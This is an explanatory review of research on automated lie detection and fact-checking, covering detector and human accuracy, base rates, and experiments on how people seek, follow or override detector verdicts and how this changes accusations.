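# How people defer to automated lie detection and fact-checking, and what that does to trust within groups

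## What automated deception detection is, and how well people and machines do it

Automated deception detection is the use of software to judge whether a person is lying or a claim is false. Such a system is a detector, and its output for a single statement is a verdict, which can be "lie", "truth", or a score between the two. Researchers have built detectors for court testimony, hotel reviews and job advertisements. The large language models behind chatbots will also give a verdict on almost any text a user pastes in.

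Whether someone accepts or ignores a detector's verdict affects whether an accusation follows and how the people involved treat each other afterwards. How much they should rely on the verdict depends on how often detectors are right and how well they would have judged alone. Unaided people do slightly better than a coin toss. Detectors that work on text average about 74% accuracy in published tests, but they can lose that advantage on unfamiliar material, and where lies are rare, most of the statements they flag as lies are honest.

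### Lie detection and fact-checking

Lying is trying to make someone believe what the speaker knows to be false. Lie detection therefore concerns what the speaker believes, while fact-checking compares the claim with the evidence. Someone who misreads a timetable and tells a friend that the last train leaves at eleven has made a false claim but has not lied. Praising a meal one disliked is a lie, but a fact-checker would find no public record that exposes it.

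Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for politics in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. A politician may sincerely believe something false, and a literally true statement can still mislead. The researchers nonetheless see a large overlap between fact-checking and lie detection, because comparing what a person said with outside evidence is also the most reliable way to catch a lie. A fact-check verdict alone does not show whether the speaker believed the claim.

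Fact-checks have the advantage that others can repeat them. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 statements by President Trump that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found that *The Washington Post* had also checked 77.4% of them. The two agreed almost completely on whether those statements were false or misleading. But the *Post*'s database held only statements its staff had already judged false or misleading, which made agreement more likely.

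Lie detection and automated fact-checking usually use different inputs. Lie detectors analyse the speaker's wording, voice, face, or physiology, as with the polygraph. Some instead measure mouse movements, keystrokes or the delay before an answer, on the principle that lying takes longer than telling the truth. Automated fact-checkers use public sources. According to Donghee Shin, the software usually picks out a checkable claim, retrieves evidence, classifies the evidence as supporting or contradicting the claim, and generates an explanation.

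Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, distinguish evidence-based fact-checking systems from feature-based ones, which look for features typical of fake news in the text itself. A feature-based system has the same weakness as a text lie detector, because it judges how a claim is written without checking it against evidence.

### Human accuracy

The standard estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had no special aids or training and had to decide in real time. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. At those rates, people would call 57% of statements true in a sample that is half lies. This tendency to judge more statements truthful than really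 are is called truth bias.

Professional experience seems to add little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that work such as policing does not significantly raise detection rates, though it also cites one study of interview transcripts in which experts reached 59.4% and laypeople 54.7%. Method helps more than experience. Interviewers who question strategically, and analysts who score a transcript against a fixed list of criteria, can reach about 70%, whereas the 54% figure is for people who judge by impression after watching or reading.

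Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail*, suggest that people may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few valid signs to find. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, favors the second explanation, arguing that most supposed cues to lying carry no information in either direction. Software can read a cue more consistently than a person, but it cannot extract information that the cue does not contain.

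Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed truth-default theory, the most influential account of why people believe others so readily. The theory holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an evident motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from a third party. Without a trigger, Levine argues, it doesn't occur to listeners that a statement might be false.

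This default is stronger than truth bias. Participants in a lie-detection experiment are no longer in the default state, because the experimenter has just asked them to look for lies, yet they still believe more than they should. In Levine's first deception experiment, even the participants he had made highly suspicious remained truth-biased. Outside the laboratory, nobody asks people to look for lies, so they are probably more exposed to deception than the 54% suggests.

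Levine first took truth bias for lazy thinking and later saw it as useful. Communication would break down if everyone had to verify everything, and since most people are honest most of the time, belief is usually correct. This benefit doesn't show up in the experiments, because by convention half of the statements in them are lies. Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, went back to Bond and DePaulo's data partly to examine what that convention implies. An automated verdict can itself be a trigger. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine extends the theory to algorithmic fact-checking and treats checking the facts as the gold standard, though one people seldom use unprompted.

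### Detector accuracy

Most research on automated lie detection uses text. Researchers collect statements they know, or think they know, to be true or false, convert the words into numbers, train a statistical model to separate the lies from the truths, and test it on other statements. The numbers may be simple counts, such as counts of pronouns or place names, or come from a language model.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this work, up to March 2025. They pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for samples that are half lies, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2 to 77.4%. Results vary widely between studies, and reviews commonly give a range of 60 to 90%. Newer techniques have barely improved accuracy. Language models trained further for the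 task beat older statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, did 1.2 points worse than the older methods. Analysts who score statements by hand also reach about 70%, so the researchers propose a ceiling of 70 to 75%.

The ceiling is an inference from this convergence, and the underlying data are weak. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify. About two in five studied fake reviews, and a quarter of all reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews in those collections came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. A model can score well on such data by learning to identify where a text came from rather than whether it is deceptive.

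For anyone who wants to use a detector, the more serious problem is that it may be less accurate on new material. Researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the models on independent data, where accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points. Some detectors fail completely. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on true and false statements of three kinds: opinions, memories and plans. The model beat earlier benchmarks when its training included the kind of statement being tested, but when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell to chance level. A detector's published accuracy therefore applies to a particular kind of statement, and a buyer has no assurance that the detector works at all on another kind.

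### Language models as lie judges

General-purpose chatbots are the lie detectors most people have access to, and they can give a verdict without special training. In the first tests, they judged statements true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people were 50 to 53% accurate and judged 59 to 64% of statements true, while the chatbots of the time judged 67 to 99% true.

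Later work showed that the direction of the error depends on the material. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's gemini-1.5-flash. The model did best on people talking about their friends, where it was 57.7% accurate and judged 71.7% of the speakers honest. But when an interviewer had questioned students about cheating in a game, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. On the short interrogation clips, it labelled 85.8% of the liars correctly but only 19.5% of the honest students, according to Cohen's news report on the study, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars matched the share that occurs naturally, because it labelled nearly everyone a liar when nearly everyone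 was honest. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that models that reason step by step before answering show less truth bias than other models, but still more than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognizing truths but poor at recognizing lies.

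*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, August 2026) reports a larger test of four models: gpt-4o, claude-sonnet-4-6, llama3 and deepseek-v4-flash. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and two sets of cheating interviews. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory's principles and once with relevant passages from its literature as well. Accuracy across the 39,200 judgements was 54.6%, almost exactly the human figure. Adding the passages made no difference to accuracy.

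The choice of theory changed how often the models classified statements as lies. Under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer checkable details and liars avoid them, the models classified 32.2% of statements as true. Under truth-default theory, they classified 88.1% as true. Accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore change how many people the system labels as liars without making it more accurate.

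Even these accuracies overstate how well the models did, because 416 of the 700 statements were honest. A judge who believed everyone would have scored 59%, more than the models did under any theory. In one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from 29% to 74% depending on the theory. The 74% came from models that called 85% of the students honest and caught about one liar in seven.

The one better result in this literature comes from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, cited by Markowitz and Levine. Language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on real court testimony, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Such testimony is labeled truthful or deceptive based on the trial's outcome, so a model may partly be predicting whom the court believed. The 2026 test used only text and did not include the newest models or models trained specifically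 for the task. It does not support the idea that a chatbot asked in the ordinary way can tell who is lying.

### Error rates and base rates

A detector can miss a lie or label an honest statement a lie, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these two kinds of mistake. The hit rate is the share of lies that the detector labels "lie", and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest statements that it labels "lie". Someone reading a "lie" verdict most needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, called precision, cannot be calculated from the two rates alone because it also depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies.

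A classifier that von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, built for an experiment on accusations can serve as an example. They trained it on 1,536 short statements about weekend plans, half of them invented. It catches 80.78% of lies and clears 52.94% of honest statements, so its false-alarm rate is 47.06%. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

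precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 statements, first with as many lies as truths and then with one lie in ten.

| | Half are lies | One in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest statements | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Lies labelled "lie" | 4,039 | 808 |
| Honest statements labelled "lie" | 2,353 | 4,235 |
| All "lie" verdicts | 6,392 | 5,043 |
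| Precision | 4,039 / 6,392 = 63% | 808 / 5,043 = 16% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column only one statement in ten is a lie, rather than half. With fewer lies to catch and more honest people to accuse by mistake, five in six "lie" verdicts are wrong. For half of them to be right at that base rate, with the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 47% to about 9%. "Truth" verdicts become more accurate, rising from 73% correct when half the statements are lies to 96% when one in ten is, but 90% of the statements were honest to begin with.

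The classifier's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate is 1.7, so a "lie" verdict multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by 1.7. Even odds become 1.7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 5. Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a ratio of 1.2. The classifier's verdict is therefore more informative than an unaided person's, but when lies are uncommon, a statement it flags is still probably true.

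One in ten is an illustration; the true base rate varies by setting and is often unknown. Better models alone do not solve the problem. The 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues found that in datasets where nine statements in ten belonged to one class, the models' predicted accuracy averaged 83.6%, whereas always choosing the larger class would have scored 90%.

### Reliance

Reliance, or deference, means letting a verdict change or replace one's own judgement. A hybrid judgement is a decision made by a person who has seen the verdict. Overreliance is following the detector when one's own judgement, or no judgement at all, would have done better. Underreliance is overriding the detector when following it would have done better. Both occur with lie detectors. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement worsened the results of an accurate model, and others in which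 people relied too heavily on algorithmic advice.

Whether deferring to a detector is a mistake depends on the base rate of lies as well as on the detector. When half the statements are lies, someone who always follows the weekend-plans classifier will be right 67% of the time, while unaided judges of the same kind of statement managed 46%, so overriding it is usually underreliance. When one statement in ten is a lie, always following the classifier gives 56% accuracy and simply believing everyone gives 90%, so following it every time is overreliance. These percentages treat a missed lie and a false accusation (calling an honest statement a lie) as equally bad. An investigator who can easily check each flagged statement might reasonably accept many false accusations to catch one more lie, but an employer who dismisses people because of a verdict could not.

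## Who asks for a lie detector's verdict, and how accusations change

Outside the laboratory, people often see a detector's verdict only if they ask for one, for example by pasting a message into a chatbot or paying for a service. Those who ask may differ from those who don't, and asking may change how they treat the answer. The main evidence on this comes from the experiment for which von Schenk and colleagues built the weekend-plans classifier. They let some people choose whether to consult it, showed its verdict to others unasked, and counted how often each group called a stranger a liar.

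### The experiment

In January 2022 the researchers recruited 986 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person described a real plan for the coming days and added a sentence or two to show that it was genuine, without knowing that they would later write a false statement. They then looked at other participants' plans, picked out those they were not going to carry out themselves, and wrote a made-up account of one of them. Two research assistants discarded the work of people who had not followed the instructions, which left one true and one false statement from each of 768 people.

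Writers earned £2 if a later reader believed their statement, whether or not it was true. If the reader didn't believe it, writers who had lied earned nothing, while those who had told the truth had a 50% chance of earning the £2.

In May 2023 a separate group of 2,040 Americans acted as judges. Each read one statement and pressed either "truth" or "lie", earning 50p for a correct answer on top of a £1.20 fee. The judges knew that half of all the statements were lies. According to their instructions, an accused writer would lose £2 even if the accusation was wrong. This overstated the harm to honest writers, who kept their even chance of the money. *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions in full.

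The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions:

- Baseline: judges decided alone and heard about the detector only afterwards.
- Forced: every judge saw the detector's verdict before deciding.
- Blocked: judges could pay 5p for the verdict, but the researchers told everyone who did so that it was unavailable and refunded the fee.
- Choice: judges could pay 5p for the verdict, and everyone who paid received it.

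People who ask for a lie detector's verdict may already be suspicious, in which case they would make more accusations even without it. The Blocked condition checks for this by showing what these people do when they ask for a verdict and don't get one.

Judges who could see or buy a verdict knew only that the detector did "moderately better" than the average person, not that it was right 67% of the time. The verdict said only "true" or "false", with no score or explanation.

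### Accusations with and without a verdict

| Condition | Judgements that were correct | Accusation rate | Accusations that were correct | Accusation rate after a "lie" verdict | Accusation rate after a "truth" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.5% | 19.2% | 40.8% | – | – |
| Blocked | 48.4% | 23.1% | 46.6% | – | – |
| Forced | 56.5% | 30.4% | 60.7% | 40.2% | 13.0% |
| Choice | 50.8% | 31.8% | 51.2% | 84.9% (buyers only) | 5.6% (buyers only) |
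| Detector alone | 66.9% | 63.9% | 63.2% | – | – |

Unaided judges called only 19.2% of the statements lies, although they knew that half were. The researchers take this as support for truth-default theory, but the payoffs could also explain it. A judge who cannot tell truth from lies expects to earn 25p from either button, but pressing "lie" takes £2 from the writer, a stranger. Even slight concern for the writer is reason enough to press "truth". The low rate shows that people were reluctant to accuse, and some may have had doubts they kept to themselves.

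Showing every judge the verdict, in the Forced condition, raised the accusation rate to 30.4%. These judges followed 87.0% of "truth" verdicts but only 40.2% of "lie" verdicts. The payoffs fit this difference. After a "truth" verdict, believing the writer was both kinder and more profitable. A "lie" verdict was correct 63% of the time, so accusing was worth about 13p more to the judge than believing, but it cost the writer £2.

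In Choice, 31.4% of judges paid for the verdict, and most of them followed it. Those who paid accused 84.9% of the writers whose statements the detector had labelled lies and 5.6% of those it had cleared. The judges who did not pay accused 19.7% of the time, almost exactly the Baseline rate.

Nearly the same share of judges, 32.2%, tried to buy the verdict in the Blocked condition. After being refused, they accused 28.1% of writers, compared with 20.8% for judges who had not asked. People who ask may well be slightly more suspicious than others, since a gap of that size would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the two groups were equally prone to accuse. Von Schenk and colleagues' conclusion that askers are not inherently more prone to accuse is therefore a little strong.

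Receiving the verdict made a much larger difference. Judges were randomly assigned to Blocked or Choice, so the people who asked for a verdict should be similar in both conditions. Askers made accusations 28.1% of the time in Blocked, where they received no verdict, and 58.1% of the time in Choice, where they received one. Their accuracy was 48.8% without the verdict and 58.1% with it, but with about 160 askers in each condition, the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the increase in accusations.

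### People who would not have asked

People who had paid for a "lie" verdict made an accusation 84.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people who were shown one without asking (the Forced condition). Von Schenk and colleagues explain the gap by supposing that about three in ten people in the Forced condition would have asked for the verdict if they could, and that these people followed it closely while the rest ignored it completely.

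The figures from Choice allow a check. Suppose that 31.4% of the judges in Forced behaved like buyers and the other 68.6% accused at 19.7% whatever the verdict was. The expected accusation rates are then:

after "lie": 0.314 × 84.9% + 0.686 × 19.7% = 40.2%

after "truth": 0.314 × 5.6% + 0.686 × 19.7% = 15.3%

The observed rates were 40.2% and 13.0%. The first matches to one decimal place, and the second is within the range chance would produce.

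This agreement does not prove the explanation, because other mixtures give the same totals. If would-be askers accused only 60% of the time after a "lie" verdict they had not paid for, the remaining judges must have accused 31% of the time. That is well above their usual rate, so they could not have been ignoring the verdict. The calculation works only if people follow a free verdict as closely as one they have bought. The researchers doubt this elsewhere in the paper, suggesting that more people might use a free detector but follow it less, since they have not committed to it by paying.

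The accuracy results fit less well with the idea that people who would not have asked for the verdict ignored it. If they had, judgements should have been equally accurate in Forced and Choice, because in both conditions the willing third would follow the detector and everyone else would judge alone. Judges were right 56.5% of the time in Forced and 50.8% in Choice. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that some of the uninterested judges used the verdict when they were shown it.

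Another experiment with paid participants found that unrequested verdicts could have a strong effect if they came early enough. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split a prize or try to steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal. Participants predicted the choices in 20 clips. For four of the clips, some participants also saw a flag saying that an algorithm had rated the contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split.

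When participants saw the flag before the clip, the gap between their predictions for the two kinds of flagged contestant grew more than fivefold, and their accuracy rose. Flags shown after the clip had a significantly weaker effect and did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants who saw the flag last mostly said they relied on their own opinion. In the sample screen that von Schenk and colleagues gave their judges, the verdict appears below the statement, so a reader would probably have partly formed an opinion before reaching it. That layout may explain some of the apparent indifference in Forced.

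In a 2023 working paper, von Schenk and colleagues simulate wider use of the detector and find that at 90% uptake people would call more than half of all statements lies. The simulation assumes that new users would be as likely to follow its verdicts as the minority who paid. In Forced, where everyone saw a verdict, the accusation rate was 30.4%. A website that shows verdicts to all its readers is closer to Forced than to the simulation, in which 90% of people choose to see them.

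### Correct and false accusations

Much of the press coverage presented the results as a warning about unfair accusations. The publisher's press release, *Lie-detection AI could provoke people into making careless accusations, researchers warn* (2024), put the accusation rate in Forced at over a third, but the paper reports 30.4%. Advanced Science News went further with its headline, *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations study finds*.

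The paper's figures are enough to work out how many statements in each condition drew correct accusations, false accusations or neither, though the paper does not give this breakdown. Multiplying the accusation rate by the share of accusations that were correct gives correct accusations as a share of all statements, and the remaining accusations are false. The counts below are out of 510 statements in each condition, 255 of them lies.

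| | Baseline | Blocked | Forced | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct accusations | 40 (7.8%) | 55 (10.8%) | 94 (18.4%) | 83 (16.3%) |
| False accusations | 58 (11.4%) | 63 (12.4%) | 61 (12.0%) | 79 (15.5%) |

In Forced, where everyone saw the verdict, judges made 54 more correct accusations and three more false ones than in Baseline, so the headline is close to wrong for that condition. It describes Choice better, because false accusations there rose by 21, but it leaves out the 43 additional liars whom the judges caught. The increase of 21 is also uncertain, since chance would produce one that large about one time in twenty.

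The comparison also makes the detector look slightly better than it should. The unaided judges did worse than chance, probably through bad luck, accusing 58 honest writers and only 40 liars. If their 98 accusations had been split evenly between honest writers and liars, 49 would have been false, and the increase in false accusations would have been 12 in Forced and 30 in Choice.

The balance between correct and false accusations also depends on how common lies are. If only one statement in ten had been a lie, and judges had accused honest and lying writers at the same rates as in the experiment, Choice would have added about 17 correct accusations and about 74 false ones per 1,000 statements, compared with Baseline. Forced would have added about 21 correct and 11 false. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people who knew that lies were rare might accuse less readily. But they suggest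 that the headline could be true of ordinary life, especially where suspicious people seek out a verdict and then act on it, even though it fits the experiment poorly.

The researchers' April 2022 pilot had similar results for people who chose to use the detector. *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2022), the first version of the working paper, reports that false accusations by these users rose by 18 percentage points, while the probability that a lie went undetected fell by 36 points.

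### Why people ask

Two-thirds of the judges turned down a detector they had been told was better than the average person. Köbis, the senior researcher, suggested in the press release that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. The paper relates the result to research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use algorithms even when they would improve a decision.

The price offers a simpler explanation. The verdict cost 5p and a correct answer paid 50p, so the verdict had to raise a judge's chance of being right by ten percentage points to pay for itself. Someone who knew the detector's accuracy would have bought it, since always following it would have raised that chance by about 20 points. But the judges were told only that it was "moderately better", and anyone who took that to mean five points was right to keep the money. Buyers were correct 58.1% of the time and non-buyers in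 the same condition 47.4%. After the fee, buyers earned an average bonus of 24.1p, barely more than the 23.7p non-buyers earned.

After the task, the researchers asked every judge what they thought of the detector and compared the answers with who had asked for a verdict. Judges who thought the detector was better compared with the average person were more likely to have asked. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was associated with a 6.5 percentage point rise in the probability of asking. When judges compared the detector with themselves, the rise was 4.7 points. Expecting more false accusations from the detector was associated with a 3.3 point drop.

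These effects are modest, and some of the favourable opinions may be a result of buying the verdict rather than a cause. Judges filled in the questionnaire after learning whether they had answered correctly, so a buyer who had just won 50p on the detector's advice had a new reason to think well of it.

Oddly, the judges' estimates of the detector's accuracy did not predict whether they had asked for its verdict. Those estimates correlated positively with the judges' ratings of the detector against themselves. On the scale that von Schenk and colleagues describe, higher numbers mean that the detector is better, so judges who thought it accurate also tended to think it better than themselves. The researchers read the correlation the opposite way, suggesting that people who think the detector accurate think themselves even better. The result therefore remains unexplained, though the judges had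 no accuracy figure and may simply have been guessing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment with game-show transcripts, found that people's general expectations of AI contribute to how far they rely on an adviser of undisclosed quality.

People can also be eager to pay for a detector. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) had 158 Japanese students estimate how much of a news article a language model had written. This task differs from judging lies, but the study measured demand across a range of prices because students could bid any amount up to 500 yen for help. On average, they first bid 202 to 207 yen for a detector based on ChatGPT and 87 to 110 yen for a conversation with another student, although the detector helped no more than the other student did.

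The students' bids for the detector equaled about 11% of the most they could earn from a final answer. Von Schenk and colleagues charged 10% of the bonus, so the two groups may have valued a verdict about equally. However, the Japanese students made 22 estimates instead of one, and their answers could not cost anyone else money. Because the American judges were offered only one price, we cannot tell whether they disliked the detector, disliked the fee or did not want to know.

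### Why askers follow the verdict

Von Schenk and colleagues began with the idea that a detector makes accusations easier by taking responsibility away from the accuser. A person who wrongly calls a colleague a liar normally has to answer for it, but with a detector they might blame the software. Köbis described AI in the press release as "an excuse for people to conveniently hide behind". If the buyers wanted such an excuse, that could explain the jump from 40.2% to 84.9% after a "lie" verdict.

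The other results give this idea little support. The researchers asked judges how guilty they would feel if they caused an honest writer to lose money. The answers did not predict who asked for a verdict, but the judges' opinions of the detector did. Buyers also followed 94.4% of the "truth" verdicts, which accused no one and so left them nothing to excuse. Belief in the detector explains why they followed both kinds of verdict, whereas a wish to avoid blame explains only the accusations. The researchers conclude that people ask partly because they want to judge more accurately and fairly.

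The guilt question is a weak test, though. It concerned an imagined feeling, and the analysis related that feeling to asking for a verdict, while the theory is mainly about acting on one. Guilt could also have opposite effects on different people. One judge who dreads making a false accusation might buy the verdict to feel less responsible, while another might decide to accuse nobody and save the 5p. Across a large group, the two reactions would cancel out.

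The judges in the experiment also had very little blame to shift, because they were anonymous and the writers could not confront them. They might feel guilty about a false accusation, but its only other consequence for them was a missed bonus. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to let the accused person learn who had made the accusation, and vary whether the accuser could cite a detector in defence. The theory may still hold in offices and families, where accusers have to answer for what they say.

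A simpler explanation fits most of the data. People who pay for information usually intend to use it, so few buyers will plan to ignore the verdict. Paying may then strengthen that intention. The data cannot separate these two effects because the judges chose for themselves whether to buy. Researchers could separate them by first asking people whether they want a verdict, then giving it free to a random half of those who say yes.

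### Other topics and relationships

No independent team appears to have repeated the four conditions. The closest thing to a replication is the 2022 pilot, which the same researchers ran a year before the main experiment. In the pilot, 33% of judges asked for a verdict, and the accusation rate was 25% without a detector and 86% when a user received a "lie" verdict. In the main experiment, the figures were 31%, 19% and 85%, so the pattern is at least stable for this task and this kind of participant.

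Each judge saw only one statement, so they had no chance to catch the detector in a mistake or learn when to trust it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's participants watched 20 clips, but they could not choose whether to see the flags, and their predictions did not harm the contestants. Neither experiment shows how people use a detector they have consulted for months.

Von Schenk and colleagues chose weekend plans as a neutral, apolitical subject, so judges had no prior reason to want a particular speaker to be lying. Judges who disliked the speaker might ask for a verdict more often, or accept it only when it confirmed what they already thought.

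The judges and writers were also strangers who would not meet again. An accusation cost the writer £2 and nothing more, whereas an accusation between friends can end the friendship, even if it is correct. People who expect to meet again have more reason to hold back from accusing each other, and perhaps more reason to check. Von Schenk and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may build up slowly and that a controlled online experiment is a poor way to measure them. Their experiment took the average judge about four minutes.

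## Why people override a detector that says "lie"

Most people who see a "lie" verdict they did not ask for still believe the speaker, as 60% did in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues. Researchers usually explain this by saying that people overrate their own judgement, tend to believe others, or dislike accusing anyone. Two experiments used sliders instead of buttons to measure how far people's answers were from the verdict. Much of that difference fits a simpler explanation, that people choose an answer between the verdict and what they would have thought without it.

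### Judges who could move the verdict

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) gave people a detector's estimate and let them change it. They cite a similar 2019 experiment by Harris, in which people judged hotel reviews with a detector's help and were right about 95% of the time, the same as the detector alone. Hotel reviews are unusually easy for software to classify, so people had little to add, and Kleinberg and Verschuere chose harder material.

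Researchers collected 1,640 statements about the most important thing the writer would do in the coming week, outside work. Some writers described a real plan, while others pretended that someone else's plan was their own. The researchers trained a classifier on word counts from 80% of the statements, and it classified 69% of the rest correctly. They then had 586 people rate the remaining statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), and paid them 25p for each correct judgement. For one group, the slider started at 50. For the other two, it started at the classifier's estimate, and one group could move it anywhere while the other could move it by at most 10 points.

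| | Correct | Lies caught | Honest statements cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

When people had full control, they did no better than people who had never seen the estimate. Their final ratings agreed with the classifier on 46.8% of statements. Chance alone would produce about 46% agreement, given how often people and the classifier each labeled a statement a lie, so the estimate had almost no effect on the ratings.

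The design made the estimate easy to override. The instructions did not include the classifier's accuracy, and for 180 of the 325 statements its estimate was within 10 points of 50, so a judge could cross the midpoint by moving the slider slightly. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the result to timing, since the judges read the statement before turning to the estimate.

On the 180 borderline statements, the classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people free to overrule it and 59% for people who could adjust its score by at most 10 points. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would help with these statements, because a reader might notice mistakes that a word count would miss, such as a visitor to London planning to take the Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station.

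The limit preserved most of the classifier's accuracy but changed the kinds of mistakes. Judges mainly used their limited adjustments to move ratings towards truth, which cleared more honest writers but also let more liars through. This improves overall accuracy when lies are rare. If one statement in ten were a lie and the rates in the table still held, the classifier would be right 62% of the time, judges who could overrule it freely 71%, and the limited judges 73%. Believing every statement would still be more accurate, at 90%.

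### Stated accuracy and confidence

Kleinberg and Verschuere later joined Loconte and colleagues for *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. This time, the team told participants how accurate a detector was and how confident it was in each verdict. They analysed answers from 373 people, who each read ten accounts of surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines. Half the accounts were deceptive, and each came with a reason the writer might have lied, such as getting more money from an insurer.

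The detector was fictitious. The researchers knew which accounts were deceptive and made up verdicts that were right either 54% or 89% of the time, and each participant saw verdicts at only one of these accuracy levels. Each verdict appeared as a position on a slider from -50 (a certain lie) to +50 (a certain truth), at one of five levels of confidence. "Indecisive" verdicts were less than 10 points from the middle, and "very confident" ones were at least 40 points away. Participants answered on an identical slider that started at 0. They received a fixed fee regardless of accuracy, and their answers did not affect the writers.

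After a "lie" verdict, people's answers were on average 19.4 points closer to the truth end of the scale than the detector's verdict, and after a "truth" verdict they were 5.3 points closer to the deception end. On average, people deviated less from the accurate detector (17.0 points after "lie" verdicts and 2.7 after "truth" verdicts) than from the poor one (21.8 and 7.8).

People deviated more from the accurate detector when its confidence was high, although Loconte and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The deviation rose from 7.9 points after its least confident "lie" verdicts to 26.4 after its most confident. For the poor detector, it rose from 5.8 to 39.5. The researchers conclude that people are averse to confident verdicts, especially accusations.

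Comparing people's area under the curve (AUC) with the detector's shows how the deviations affected accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest statement has a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen deceptive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. People who saw the accurate detector's verdicts reached 0.76, well below the detector's 0.90. People who saw the poor detector's verdicts reached 0.57, compared with the detector's 0.54, a difference small enough to be chance.

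### Averaging the verdict with one's own view

People's answers can deviate more from the detector's verdict as its confidence grows, even if they don't distrust that confidence. Someone who ignored the detector and answered +14 every time would be 19 points away from a verdict of -5 and 59 points away from a verdict of -45.

A more realistic reader takes some account of the verdict. Suppose that people give it a weight w between 0 and 1, and give the remaining weight to their own view:

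answer = w × verdict + (1 − w) × own view

deviation = answer − verdict = (1 − w) × (own view − verdict)

This model is an illustration and does not appear in the paper. The average verdict was about -25 for "lie" and +25 for "truth", so the reported deviations give two equations:

(1 − w) × (own view + 25) = 19.4

(1 − w) × (own view − 25) = −5.3

Subtracting the second from the first gives 50 × (1 − w) = 24.7, so w is about 0.5 and readers' own views average about +14, on the truthful side. The same calculation for each detector gives a weight of about 0.6 for the accurate one and 0.4 for the poor one. In this model, the deviation grows as the verdict moves away from the reader's own view. It is larger after "lie" verdicts because the reader starts on the truthful side.

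The paper's supplement lists the average deviation at each level of confidence, which allows a stricter check. Adding that deviation to the midpoint of each level gives people's average answer. The model columns show the best-fitting weights, 0.56 for the accurate detector and 0.37 for the poor one, with people's own views at +16 and +11 respectively.

| Verdict (midpoint) | Answer, 89% detector | Model | Answer, 54% detector | Model |
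|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident (-45) | -19 | -18 | -6 | -9 |
| Lie, confident (-34.5) | -9 | -12 | -7 | -6 |
| Lie, moderately confident (-24.5) | -10 | -7 | -3 | -2 |
| Lie, poorly confident (-14.5) | -3 | -1 | +1 | +2 |
| Lie, indecisive (-5) | +3 | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| Truth, indecisive (+5) | +13 | +10 | +11 | +9 |
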